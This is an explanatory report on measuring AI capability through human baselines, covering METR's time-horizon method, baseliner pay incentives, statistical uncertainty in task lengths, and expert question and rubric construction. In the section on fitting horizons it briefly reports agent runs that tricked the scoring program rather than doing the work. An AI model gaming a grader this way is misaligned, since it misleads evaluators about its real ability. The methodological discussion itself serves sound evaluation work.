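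METR gave Transformer no comment before publication and appears not to have answered Witkin directly. On 22 January 2026, METR (2026) published the nearest thing to a reply, a set of notes on the limits of time horizons by one of the paper's main authors. He agrees that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than METR's baseliners. He maintains that random errors in the baselines barely affect the trend, and that even errors that grow with task length would not change it much, because the tasks range from seconds to many hours. He also says that METR did only as much baselining as it had to, because it was so expensive. He does not mention recruitment through METR's network or payment by the hour in the notes, so those two objections remain unanswered.

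METR recruited publicly as well as through private contacts. Its early-2025 notice was open to engineers anywhere in the world, and a copy appeared on the website of New Zealand's effective altruism community. Effective altruism is a movement with close ties to AI safety, so an advertisement there reaches strangers who are rather similar to the people METR already knows.

METR could inexpensively test whether the source of its baseliners matters by taking ten one-hour tasks that it has already baselined, hiring three engineers for each through a marketplace, and comparing the times. At the rates in its notice, this would cost about $5,000 if two of the three succeed on each task. A commenter on Witkin's article proposed a similar test, asking him to predict how a different sample would perform and then find a group to run it. An organisation that can't afford such a test can still report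 what share of its contributors came through its own contacts.

### What METR's scheme costs

The notice makes it possible to price a baseline fairly exactly. METR offered $100 an hour and two bonuses. Anyone who completed a task earned an extra $50 for each hour that baseliners took on it on average, and the person who completed it fastest earned a further $100 for each of those hours. (On tasks with a continuous score, the second bonus went to the highest scorer.) If nobody succeeded, the baseliners shared the bonus equally. METR advertised bonuses of up to $150 an hour, which implies that one person could collect both. The cost of a task is then

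*cost = T × (100k + 50s + 100)*

Here *T* is the average number of hours, *k* is the number of people who attempt the task and *s* is the number who succeed. The final 100 is the larger bonus, which METR pays whether or not anyone succeeds.

If three people each spend eight hours on a task and two complete it, METR pays $2,400 in base pay, a $400 bonus to each person who completes it and another $800 to the faster of the two, for a total of $4,000. The faster person earns $2,000, the other successful one $1,200 and the third $800. METR gets two usable completion times at $2,000 each. If all three people fail, it pays $3,200 and gets no completion time.

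Longer tasks raise these costs. Two baselines on each of 50 tasks of 32 hours take 3,200 hours, or $320,000 in base pay. If everyone succeeds, bonuses double that to $640,000. A rough public estimate from early 2026 for the same project was higher, at more than $1 million for the baselines alone.

Failed attempts could account for most of the gap. Kwa and colleagues report 286 successes out of 558 attempts in one place and out of about 460 in another, so between 51% and 62% of attempts produced a usable time. They add that the success rate on longer tasks was often below 50%. If the project needs two successful baselines per task and half of all attempts fail, it has to pay for four attempts per task.

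| Attempts per 32-hour task | Successes | Cost of 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2, base pay only | 2 | $320,000 |
| 2, with bonuses | 2 | $640,000 |
| 4, with bonuses | 2 | $960,000 |
| 5, with bonuses | 2 | $1,120,000 |

The last two rows are based on the assumption that people who fail spend as long working as people who succeed. This is probably too pessimistic, since many give up early.

Specialists may also want more than $100 an hour. Even with no failures, the total would reach a million dollars at a base rate of about $156, if bonuses rose in proportion. Jaffe and Sherburn put the cost of their machine-learning researchers at $119 an hour. The average human attempt at a TasteVal task cost $9,123, including computing and the AI assistant that wrote the code, compared with $282 for an attempt by the best model. If each of the 24 researchers made one attempt, the baseline cost about $219,000.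 A hundred human attempts at $9,123 each would cost $912,000, although TasteVal attempts may take longer than 32 hours. These figures exclude screening and the salaries of the staff who recruit people and watch the recordings.

METR's earlier baselines were cheaper. In the discussion under *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of the paper's authors put the cost of baselining at over $150,000, excluding software and task payments. The paper used 2,529 hours of baselines, so if that sum covers all of them, METR spent about $60 an hour. That fits the lower rates of the time. Witkin quotes base pay of $50 to $100 an hour for the HCAST baselines, plus bonuses. An organisation that budgets from an old paper's costs may therefore get less than half the hours it expected.

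### How pay distorts the data

Witkin also criticises METR for paying people by the hour while measuring how many hours they took. Only the fastest person on each task won the speed bonus, so he reasons that the average baseliner earned more by working slowly.

The argument holds for a baseliner who has no other work available. Suppose three baseliners attempt an eight-hour task, and one of them will succeed but has no chance of being the fastest. Working one more hour earns that person $100 in base pay and about $17 more in completion bonus, because it raises the average time by 20 minutes. If another task is available, an hour on it earns the same $100, plus about $25 in expected completion bonus (assuming an even chance of success) and about $33 as an equal share of the speed bonus. The total is $158 rather than $117, so the baseliner earns more by finishing and moving on. A baseliner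 who might be the fastest has even more reason to hurry, because the $800 speed bonus is at stake.

Kwa and colleagues describe a distortion of this second kind, in which their pay scheme gave contractors a reason to guess quickly or give up early so they could move to tasks where they expected to earn more. They think this partly explains why the baseliners did so badly on long tasks. The baseliners' success rate fell to 50% on tasks of about an hour and a half, even though they had up to eight hours for each task. Dawdling makes the recorded times too long, but giving up early tends to make them too short, because METR averages only the successful attempts and the slower people have dropped out. Nobody seems to have measured which effect was larger, so Witkin's claim that METR's scheme probably inflated the times is plausible but unproven.

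The incentives were worse for tasks that no baseliner completed. METR used to pay outside authors $300 for each hour that a professional would need to complete their task, and had paid out over $100,000 by the time it stopped accepting submissions in November 2024. METR's *Quality Assurance* required each author to find a tester, who attempted the task and timed the work, and let the two split the bounty however they liked. If a task took the tester ten hours, the bounty would be $3,000, but reporting twelve hours would raise it to $3,600.

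*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes a task that no baseliner completed. METR's estimate of its length therefore depended mainly on the hours that the contributor's own tester had reported, and both of them earned more if that number was higher. The contributor vouches for his own honesty and trusts his tester's, but the arrangement bothered him. He also noticed that METR's data gave 18 hours for the easy version of his task and 10 for the hard one.

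There is no evidence here that anyone lied. METR had some protection against lying because it asked testers to log their progress about every half hour and, for programming tasks, to save their code as they went. It also encouraged them to use AI, which would have made their times shorter than those of unaided people. These influences shift the reported times in different directions by unknown amounts, and METR had no independent measurement to check them against.

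To check how much this mattered, the contributor recalculated METR's trend using only tasks with real baselines and found almost no difference. Either way, the long-run trend implied that AI would complete month-long tasks before 2030. He tentatively suggests that either METR had corrected its estimates well, or most of the estimated tasks were too hard for any AI system of the time, so their exact length hardly affected the result.

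If the second reason is the main one, the reassurance is only temporary, as he points out. AI systems have improved a great deal since, and the results now depend much more on the long tasks. METR's January 2026 update has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but only five have measured human times and the rest have estimates (METR, 2026). In the original set, six of 14 had measured times. METR has since warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

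### Paying for effort without buying an answer

Every pay rule rewards something, and the lead's task is to make sure that it isn't the number under study.

| Pay rule | What it rewards | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly rate | Working longer | Times too long |
| Fixed fee per task | Finishing sooner | Rushed work, low scores |
| Bonus for success | Picking tasks one can finish | Few attempts at hard tasks |
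| Bonus for the fastest | Skipping checks, giving up when behind | More failures, times too short |
| Bounty per hour of task length | Reporting more hours | Tasks seem harder than they are |

The bounty problem is the simplest to fix. The organisation picks the tester from its own pool and pays the tester directly. It sets the author's fee before testing begins, perhaps in broad bands for short, medium and long tasks. The author then gains nothing if the tester reports a long time, and the tester has no reason to do the author a favour.

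Paying baseliners a fixed fee removes the incentive to work slowly. Liu and colleagues paid $200 for each finished task, with a limit of five hours, on condition that people made a reasonable effort. Someone who used all five hours earned $40 an hour, and someone who stopped after two earned $100 an hour. The effort condition seems to have worked to some extent, since people reported using most of their time. Scores still varied a lot, which the team attributed partly to differences in motivation. A flat fee doesn't reward people for spending a fifth hour rechecking their work. *STREAM (ChemBio)* lists financial rewards for high performance among the ways to get people to show what they can do, and Liu and colleagues could have offered a modest bonus for good scores.

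Fixing the time avoids much of the problem. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, METR gave its baseliners eight hours and told them to get the best score they could. Nobody can earn more by working slowly in a fixed session, so hourly pay does no harm. Fixing the time works only for tasks with a range of possible scores, because when a task can only succeed or fail, researchers often want to know how long it takes.

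In that case an hourly rate with bonuses is defensible, with a few changes from METR's version. METR multiplied its bonuses by the hours baseliners took, including the recipient's own hours, so everyone gained a little when anyone was slow. The lead can instead base the bonus on the task's expected length, estimated from a pilot, and announce it in advance. To discourage people from giving up early, the lead can reserve part of the pay for people who either finish or work for a minimum time, and ask anyone who stops to explain why. The explanations help the lead distinguish people who got stuck on the task from people who left for unrelated reasons, such as collecting their children, since the data records both as failures.

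Recordings make these rules enforceable. Kwa and colleagues recorded baseliners' screens and audio, mainly to prevent cheating, but the same recordings can reveal long idle periods or a timer left running over lunch. Contributors need to agree to being recorded before they start, and some good ones will refuse. A lead can have a random sample of sessions reviewed instead of all of them. If a reviewer checks one session in ten, a person who pads all ten of their attempts has a 35% chance of going unnoticed, assuming the padding is visible on the recording. Checking one in five lowers that chance to 11%. Someone who pads a single attempt will usually get away with it, but one padded attempt does far less damage than ten. The reviewer should not be the person who recruited the contributor, or anyone whose pay depends on the task's length.

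## Timing experts to measure how hard a task is

METR's time horizon is the best-known AI measurement that depends on timing people. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-4 could complete tasks that take a programmer about 4 minutes, GPT-5 tasks of 3 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 tasks of 12 hours. These figures are all in human working time, so if the people METR timed had taken twice as long on every task, GPT-5 would have a horizon of 6 hours without being any more capable.

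METR measures tasks by how long they take people because ordinary benchmarks have no common scale. Models soon master a benchmark, researchers write a harder one, and nobody can compare scores on the two. As *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out, no single benchmark was easy enough for GPT-2 and hard enough for the models of 2025. Using human time lets METR put tasks that take a second and tasks that take a day on the same scale.

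### From timed attempts to a horizon

METR generally gives a baseliner the same instructions and tools as the AI agent, and asks them to finish the task as quickly as possible. A program scores each solution, and METR combines the times of the people who passed using a geometric mean (the *n*th root of the product of *n* times). *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyses METR's public data and puts the typical number of human attempts at about four per task.

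Suppose four engineers attempt a debugging task and two succeed, one in 40 minutes and the other in 90. The geometric mean of the successful times is √(40 × 90) = 60 minutes, so METR would record a one-hour task. The ordinary average is 65 minutes. The two averages differ more when one person is very slow. For times of 1, 2 and 8 hours, the ordinary average is 3 hours 40 minutes and the geometric mean is about 2 hours 30 minutes. The geometric mean suits working times because differences between people tend to grow in proportion to the length of the task. Someone who works at half the usual speed takes an extra half-hour on a half-hour task and an extra day on a day-long one.

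The AI agent then attempts each task, usually six times. METR's reviewers look for runs in which the agent tricked the scoring program instead of doing the work, and rescore them. For each model, METR then fits a logistic curve, which relates the chance of success to the logarithm of human time:

*ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t*

Here *p* is the model's chance of success on a task that takes people *t* minutes. A higher *α* means a more capable model, and *β* determines how quickly success falls off each time the task doubles in length. At *p* = 0.5 the left side is zero, which gives

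*50% time horizon = 2^(α/β) minutes*

With *α* = 6 and *β* = 1, the horizon is 2⁶, or 64 minutes. The same model should succeed 88% of the time on 16-minute tasks and 12% of the time on tasks that take a little over four hours. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which for this model is about 24 minutes.

The 80% horizon is not an independent measurement, because it is calculated from the same two numbers as the 50% horizon, *α* and *β*. Suppose a new model does much better on long tasks and just as well on short ones. The fitted curve becomes flatter, perhaps with *α* = 3.5 and *β* = 0.5. The 50% horizon doubles to 128 minutes, but the 80% horizon falls to 19 minutes, although the model has not got worse at anything. METR acknowledges this problem and says a more flexible curve would be better.

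A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so it isn't 50% on every two-hour task. GPT-5, for example, once had a measured horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

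Nguyen and Fithian found this pattern throughout METR's data. In 83% of cases, a model's runs at a task either all succeeded or all failed. A curve based on human time alone, with independent runs, would predict about 60%. Running a model again on the same task therefore adds little information, as does a second attempt by the same person. A better estimate needs more tasks, and somebody has to time people on each of them.

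### How many people METR timed

The 2025 time-horizon paper by Kwa and colleagues combined three sets of tasks. The easiest set has 66 single steps of software work that each take between 1 and 30 seconds. Another set has 97 tasks from HCAST, and the hardest set has seven tasks from RE-Bench.

For *RE-Bench* (2024), Wijk and colleagues collected 71 eight-hour attempts from 61 machine-learning experts. The expert scored above zero in 82% of attempts and matched or beat a strong reference solution in 24%. To include a task with a range of scores in a curve fitted to successes and failures, researchers have to choose a pass mark. If any score above zero is a pass, an "eight-hour task" is one that about four in five experts can do in eight hours, compared with about one in four if the pass mark is the reference solution.

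HCAST instead fixes the standard and lets the time vary. Rein and colleagues (2025) collected 563 attempts at its 189 tasks, totalling more than 1,500 hours. This averaged about three attempts per task and less than three hours per attempt.

METR released a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1, in January 2026. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. METR revised the human times for 26 of the changed tasks.

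| | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Long tasks with timed attempts | 6 | 5 |
| Horizon of GPT-4 (1106 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| Horizon of GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |

The models in the table did not change between the two columns. METR attributes the shifts mainly to the new tasks and to chance differences between runs, and to a small extent to new software for running the tests. It had no rigid rule for which tasks belong in the suite, and it thinks the new ones probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

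Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the 228 tasks, or about 66, have no valid human time, because either nobody could obtain one or too few people succeeded. METR fills the gap with an expert's estimate or with the time a tester took when checking the task. These substitutes supply the length of 26 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more (84%), compared with about 40 of the 197 shorter tasks (20%). A strong model's horizon therefore depends mostly on people's estimates of how long the work would take, rather than on the timed work that mostly determines a weak model's horizon.

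In a progress report the following month, METR (2026) wrote that the tasks behind its original horizons had mostly taken contractors eight hours or less, and that it needed to build much longer ones. It added these in an update on 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new suite includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, as well as more open-ended tasks, some of which test judgement. The update itself, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers difficulty estimation and baselining together in one appendix. The two belong together because few organisations can pay several experts to spend weeks on the same task, and many engineers no longer work without AI.

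An organisation that relies on estimates can at least check how accurate its estimators are. For example, it could ask three experts to estimate the length of 20 tasks that it has already timed, without showing them the results. If their estimates are typically 70% of the measured times, it can divide their other estimates by 0.7, and the spread around 70% shows how far off any single estimate could be. This correction may not hold for much longer tasks, because people who are good at judging four-hour tasks may be poor at judging 100-hour ones, so the organisation should still time a few of the longest.

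Timing the parts of a long task separately and adding them up usually misses some of the work, though it would be cheaper. METR does not count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. Its long tasks are more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault. Someone given only the third fault, with the first two already explained, has an easier job than someone who has to find all three.

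### How well a few attempts fix a task's length

The spread between people limits what two or three timings can show. Suppose that the logarithms of people's times have a standard deviation of ln 2, so that someone one standard deviation slower than typical takes twice as long. With *n* successful attempts, the geometric mean is then likely (with 95% confidence) to be within this factor of the typical time:

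*factor = 2^(1.96 / √n)*

| Successful attempts | Factor either way | Plausible range for a recorded 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 | 2.1 to 31 hours |
| 2 | 2.6 | 3.1 to 21 hours |
| 4 | 2.0 | 4.1 to 16 hours |
| 8 | 1.6 | 4.9 to 13 hours |
| 32 | 1.3 | 6.3 to 10 hours |

The formula requires a known value for the spread. Two attempts are far too few to measure it, since two people who happen to finish within five minutes of each other would make it look tiny. Researchers have to estimate it from the other tasks in the suite.

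Published times can look much more exact than this. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus cites a task from METR's collection in which people write code to process payments and avoid duplicates across time zones and currencies. Its recorded length is 23 hours 37 minutes. If that figure came from two successful attempts with the spread assumed above, the typical time could be anywhere from 9 to 62 hours.

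A model's horizon is much less uncertain than the length of any one task, because random errors partly cancel. If the times for 25 tasks near a model's horizon are each uncertain by a factor of 2.6, their average is uncertain by a factor of only about 1.2. This is another reason to spread attempts over more tasks.

Adding more tasks does not average out errors that the tasks share. Awkward software slows everyone down, and if a few baseliners do many of the tasks, their working speed can affect the whole suite. The strongest people may also end up with the hardest tasks, either because they choose them or because the lead wants somebody to succeed. A lead can reduce this last problem by assigning tasks at random among qualified people and giving each person a mixture of long and short ones.

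The model's results add further uncertainty. Fitting a curve requires failures as well as successes, so when a model solves most of the hardest tasks, there is little data to set the upper end of the estimate. Lee reports that METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy."

Adding more long tasks narrows the interval. The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate with the original suite and 2.3 times with Time Horizon 1.1. Some of that improvement is illusory, though, because METR calculates its intervals by repeatedly resampling the tasks and the model's runs, and treats the human time for each task as exact, even when it is an expert's guess rather than a measurement.

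### People who do not finish

Leaving out failed attempts can make a task look much shorter than it is. Suppose five engineers would need 2, 4, 6, 10 and 16 hours to finish a task, but each must stop after eight. Only the first three finish, and the geometric mean of their times is 3.6 hours. The geometric mean for all five would be 6 hours.

A failed attempt still provides information if somebody recorded how long it lasted. An engineer who was still working when the eight hours ran out would have needed more than eight. That is enough to find the median in this example, because the third-fastest person took 6 hours, however long the other two would have needed. Medical researchers face a similar problem with patients who are still alive when a study ends, and the statistical methods for handling it are well established.

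Another approach is to divide all the hours worked by the number of successes. The five engineers worked 2 + 4 + 6 + 8 + 8 = 28 hours and produced three solutions, so each solution took an average of 9.3 hours of labour. An employer would care about this figure if they had to pay for failed work and throw it away. It differs from the time the task takes someone who can do it, so a report should state which of the two it is measuring.

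Both methods have trouble with people who stop for reasons unrelated to the task, such as better pay elsewhere. Someone who leaves after an hour has shown only that they needed more than an hour. A wrong answer submitted after three hours is a different case, because the person believed they had finished.

#### The baseliners' own horizon

Experts' failed attempts also make it possible to measure people on the same scale as models. METR defines a horizon as the task length at which half of attempts succeed. By that measure, its baseliners have a horizon of about 90 minutes, compared with 214 minutes for GPT-5.

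The comparison with models is unfair to the baseliners. Some of them left early to earn more elsewhere, which models don't do. Task length is also based only on the people who succeeded. If they took two hours, the task counts as a two-hour task, even though others may have worked on it just as long and failed. The method therefore doesn't ensure that a professional can reliably do a two-hour task in two hours.

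People's success also falls off more slowly than a model's as tasks get longer. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) cites an analysis that fits this curve to success rates:

*chance of success = exp(−(t/s)^κ)*

Here *s* sets the overall scale, and a smaller *κ* means a slower decline. The analysis found a *κ* of about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. Because of this difference, a person and a model with the same 50% horizon can have very different uses. Suppose both have a horizon of 90 minutes and the model has a *κ* of 0.75. On tasks 16 times as long (24 hours), the formula gives the person a 14% chance of success and the model 0.4%. On tasks a sixteenth as long (under six minutes), the person has a 78% chance and the model 92%.

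These curves cannot show whether people become less likely to fail the longer they work on a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* explains that some tasks of a given length are much easier than others, and averaging over easy and hard tasks produces the same slow decline even if the risk of failure stays constant within each task. Distinguishing between these explanations requires repeated runs at the same task, which are cheap for models and very expensive for people.

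*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* compares a model's success rate with people's on tasks of the same length, rather than finding the length at which the model's success falls to 50%. People succeed at month-long tasks less than half the time, so a model could match them without reaching 50%. The writer argues that METR's fixed 50% threshold therefore probably understates how fast models are approaching human level. Replacing METR's human baseline with a stronger one moved the estimated date of human-level performance from early to late 2026, a fairly small change, although the writer concedes that the horizons themselves are quite sensitive to the baseline.

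### What the errors do to the trend

In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (29 November 2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, repeated METR's analysis without treating human times as exact, to test how much these problems matter. The new version allows for the small number of attempts, the failures, and the tasks that no person completed.

| Change to the analysis | Effect |
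|---|---|
| Include the uncertainty in human times | Confidence intervals widen by 14% |
| Count failed attempts | Horizons rise by 28–47% |
| Shift human times by the spread between people | Horizons move by a factor of 2.3 either way |
| Any of the variations | Doubling time moves by less than 10% |

The intervals widen only slightly because random errors in human times cancel out across tasks and the choice of tasks already made the intervals wide. If the 14% widening applies on a logarithmic scale, the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 would go from 170–729 minutes to roughly 156–818 minutes.

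Failed attempts have a larger effect, in the direction the five engineers would suggest. Tasks turn out to be longer than METR recorded, so models that solve them look more capable. A horizon of 320 minutes would rise to between 410 and 470. Witkin makes the opposite complaint, that METR's times are too long.

The factor of 2.3 is a worst case, in which every baseliner is unrepresentative in the same direction. Multiplying all human times by 2.3 multiplies every horizon by 2.3, so the result also suggests that the typical spread between people is about 2.3, somewhat more than the factor of 2 assumed in the table of attempts. With the larger spread, two attempts would determine a task's length only to within a factor of about 3.2, and eight to within about 1.8. It is quite possible for all the baseliners to be unrepresentative in the same direction. On their own code, METR's maintainers were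 faster than outside baseliners by a much larger factor, so the choice between newcomers and insiders can matter more than the differences among newcomers.

A constant error doesn't change the doubling time. If every horizon is 2.3 times too long, the whole trend line is too high by the same amount, but its slope is correct. The error does change the dates that people read off the line. A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, so at 131 days per doubling, any given horizon would arrive about five months earlier or later than forecast. Counting failures would bring that date forward by about seven to ten weeks.

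Errors in the recorded times distort the doubling time only if they change with the length of the task. Stronger baseliners may have done the harder tasks, a bias that ErnestScribbler names and that METR's public data cannot rule out. Suppose the recorded times are right for one-minute tasks but only half of what a typical professional would need for 16-hour tasks, with the error growing steadily in between. A model series that appears to have gone from 1 minute to 16 hours would then have doubled 10.9 times instead of the measured 9.9. The true doubling time would be about 9% shorter, or 119 days instead of 131. To shorten the doubling time by a third, the error would have to grow to a factor of about 30.

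ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to test this. If an evaluation organisation published an anonymous code for the baseliner who made each attempt, anyone could check whether the people who did the long tasks were also faster than others on the short ones.

Other choices have changed the trend more than human times seem to. The switch to Time Horizon 1.1 cut the doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth, at least twice the effect of any change in ErnestScribbler's analysis. (The two trends cover slightly different sets of models, because METR estimated fewer with the new suite.) In March 2026, METR (2026) also described a mistake in regularisation, a part of the curve fitting that discourages extreme values. Correcting it reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. METR observes that, as models master more of the suite, its results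 are becoming more sensitive to such choices.

Readers can therefore rely on METR's trend to judge how fast AI is improving, despite its thin baselines. They should be much more careful about using it to judge whether a particular model can do a day's work, because how much work fits in a day depends on who is doing it.

### Whether human time predicts difficulty for AI

A perfectly measured human time would still be of little use if it had nothing to do with how hard a task is for a model. Nguyen and Fithian tested the connection on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They used item-response theory, a set of methods from educational testing that estimates how able each student is and how hard each question is from the pattern of right and wrong answers. METR's formula makes difficulty rise by the same amount each time human time doubles. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this assumption with a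 flexible curve, *f*, which can rise steeply in some places and hardly at all in others:

*ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂ t)*

Their fullest version also lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and allows for related tasks being hard or easy together.

Difficulty rises fairly steadily with human time over most of the range, but it barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. A model that can do 3-minute tasks is close to doing 30-minute ones. Getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours is much harder, although both steps are tenfold increases and look the same size on METR's chart.

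Nguyen and Fithian's flexible curves also predicted results better than the straight line did, on all 12 measures of accuracy. To test this, they divided the 79 families of related tasks into five groups, fitted the curves to four groups and predicted results on the fifth, then repeated this for each group. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, such as those of the GPT-4 era, and some of these models' new horizons fall outside METR's original 95% intervals. For the strongest models the old and new curves nearly coincide, so the finding changes estimates of past AI progress more than estimates for current models.

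The cause of the flat stretch is unclear. Nguyen and Fithian assume that the human times are well measured, so their analysis cannot distinguish a real plateau in difficulty from poor timing. Poor timing could be part of the cause, because baseliners spent so much of their time on short tasks reading the instructions. Two equally hard tasks could have recorded times of 5 and 15 minutes because one has three pages of instructions, which a model reads in seconds. METR could test this by measuring the reading time in a sample of recordings, subtracting it, and fitting the curve again.

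Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these ability scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match), and more closely than the corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore measure general ability at software tasks well, even if its labels in minutes and hours are somewhat wrong in the middle. The match is partly luck, because it depends on the flat stretch being short. The longest tasks in METR's data at the time took about 30 hours, and the relationship may not stay straight beyond that.

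Outside software, human time is often a poorer guide to how hard a task is for AI. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of everyday computer work, 76% of the tasks that were hard for people were also hard for agents. But so were 44% of the tasks that people found easy, often because they required precise timing or close attention to what was on the screen. Nguyen and Fithian mention an earlier METR study in which human time had little correlation with AI success at understanding videos. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) compared human times with AI difficulty on 1,676 tasks from several benchmarks and found a correlation of about 0.42, which leaves most of the variation unexplained.

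The link can also weaken when models move from a test suite to real work in the same field. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. At OpenAI, models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes, after Naam adjusted for unclear requests and faulty tools. At Google, the equivalent task length was about 9 minutes. Extrapolations of METR's trend are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

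Naam attributes most of this gap to the messiness of real work, but accepts that a specialist may be up to ten times faster than METR's recorded times. The choice of whom to time therefore probably explains a good deal of the gap. If the companies measured task length by how long their own experienced staff would need, a factor of ten would account for most of the gap on a logarithmic scale and leave a factor of three or four for everything else. The comparison also uses extrapolated horizons, because METR had not measured the newest models on its old suite. It is decent evidence that "a 10-hour horizon" does not mean ten hours of an OpenAI engineer's work, and weaker evidence that the trend itself is wrong.

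Before paying for hundreds of hours of expert work, an organisation that wants time horizons for a new field can check whether they will be meaningful. It needs perhaps 50 tasks, a single expert's rough estimate of how long each one takes, and several models of different strength. If the models' success rate falls as the estimated time rises, proper baselines are worth paying for. If it doesn't, as with the video tasks, timing more people will measure task length more precisely without showing what makes the tasks hard, and the money would be better spent on finding that out.

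## Collecting and checking expert questions and grades

Timing people on a task is useful only if the task is sound and someone can tell a right answer from a wrong one. Both usually depend on experts. In ChinaTalk's *AI Evals for the Situation Room, Explained*, Florian Brand of the AI company Prime Intellect describes how benchmark builders first hired undergraduates to write questions, then doctoral students, then specialists, as models caught up with each group. The specialists are sometimes slightly wrong, and models now catch some of their mistakes.

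### From brief to accepted question

The human-data lead starts with a brief that sets out the subject, the difficulty, the answer format and a few examples of good and bad questions. An expert drafts a question with its answer and a full explanation. A second expert then solves it without seeing the answer. If their answers differ, the two experts compare their reasoning to find out whether the answer key is wrong, the question can be read in two ways, or the solver made a mistake. The first expert then revises the question, and someone who has not seen the earlier version solves it. The lead accepts the question if the answers now match.

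A second expert who checks a question by following the writer's explanation step by step can easily make the same error as the writer. Teams are tempted to check this way because paying the second expert to solve the question independently can cost nearly as much as paying the first to write it.

Rein, Hou and colleagues (2023) built this process into the pay scheme for *GPQA*, a set of 448 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Two experts in the writer's field answered each question, with a revision in between, and then three skilled people from other fields answered it with full use of the web. Writers earned bonuses when the experts were right and when the people from other fields were wrong. The first bonus alone would have encouraged easy questions, and the second alone would have encouraged obscure or mistaken ones. Both groups answering the questions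 also earned more for correct answers, which gave them a reason to make an effort.

The outsiders scored 34% after spending more than half an hour on a typical question, and the experts scored 65%. Even after Rein and colleagues discounted mistakes that the experts recognised in hindsight, the figure was only 74%, so about a quarter of expert answers still conflicted with the key. They also released a stricter subset of 198 questions on which the experts agreed with the key and most outsiders failed. With four options, a validator who guesses will agree with a wrong key one time in four, and two who guess will both agree with it one time in 16. (Experts who share a misconception will agree with it far more often.)

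Few people can write research-level mathematics problems, so Epoch AI enlisted more than 70 mathematicians to write hundreds of them for FrontierMath, in collaboration with OpenAI. Because the problems are original, a model can't simply recall a published solution. Each problem has a definite answer that a program can check, so the experts write and referee problems but don't have to grade proofs. However, a model can still get the right answer through an argument no mathematician would accept.

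The project also shows why a brief should name the funder. Some contributors learned only in December 2024 that OpenAI had funded the work and had access to much of it. Epoch AI later called its lack of openness a mistake. A mathematician who would refuse to help an AI company needs to know about such funding before writing any problems.

### Rubrics and the people who apply them

Many questions can be answered well in more than one way, so graders need a rubric, a written list of criteria. OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025) is one of the largest examples. It contains 5,000 conversations about health, and 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries wrote 48,562 criteria for judging the replies. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. A reply's score is the points it earns divided by the most it could earn.

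Suppose a rubric gives 10 points for telling the user to call an ambulance and 5 for asking when the pain began, and deducts 8 for suggesting an unsafe dose. A reply that recommends an ambulance and suggests an unsafe dose, but doesn't ask about the pain, scores (10 − 8) / 15, or 13%. Physicians will rarely disagree about whether the reply mentions an ambulance, though they may disagree about whether it is "poor". They can still disagree about which criteria to use and how many points each gets, but the lead can deal with that once instead of for every reply.

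Even a good rubric needs testing on graders. In a calibration round, all the graders mark the same 20 or 30 answers, compare their marks and explain the differences. The lead rewrites the instructions that caused disagreement, then repeats the round with new answers, because graders who have discussed an answer will agree on it even if the instructions haven't improved.

Once the main work begins, the lead mixes in gold items, whose correct grades are already known, to catch graders who are careless or have drifted from the standard. The lead needs more than a handful of these, because a short test passes too many careless graders. If graders must get 18 out of 20 right, someone who is wrong on 5% of answers passes 92% of the time, and someone who is wrong on 20% passes 21% of the time. Requiring 45 out of 50 raises the first pass rate to 96% and cuts the second to 5%.

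Gold items tend to be clear cases, because experts can settle their grades, so they reveal little about how well graders handle borderline answers. To check those, the lead has a second person independently grade a random share of the work. If a project has 1,000 answers, gets a second grade on 200 of them, and gets a third on the 16% of those 200 where the graders differ, it needs 1,232 grades. Grading every answer twice would take 2,160, including third grades at the same rate. Double-grading only a sample measures how often graders disagree, but it corrects grades only on the 200 answers in the sample.

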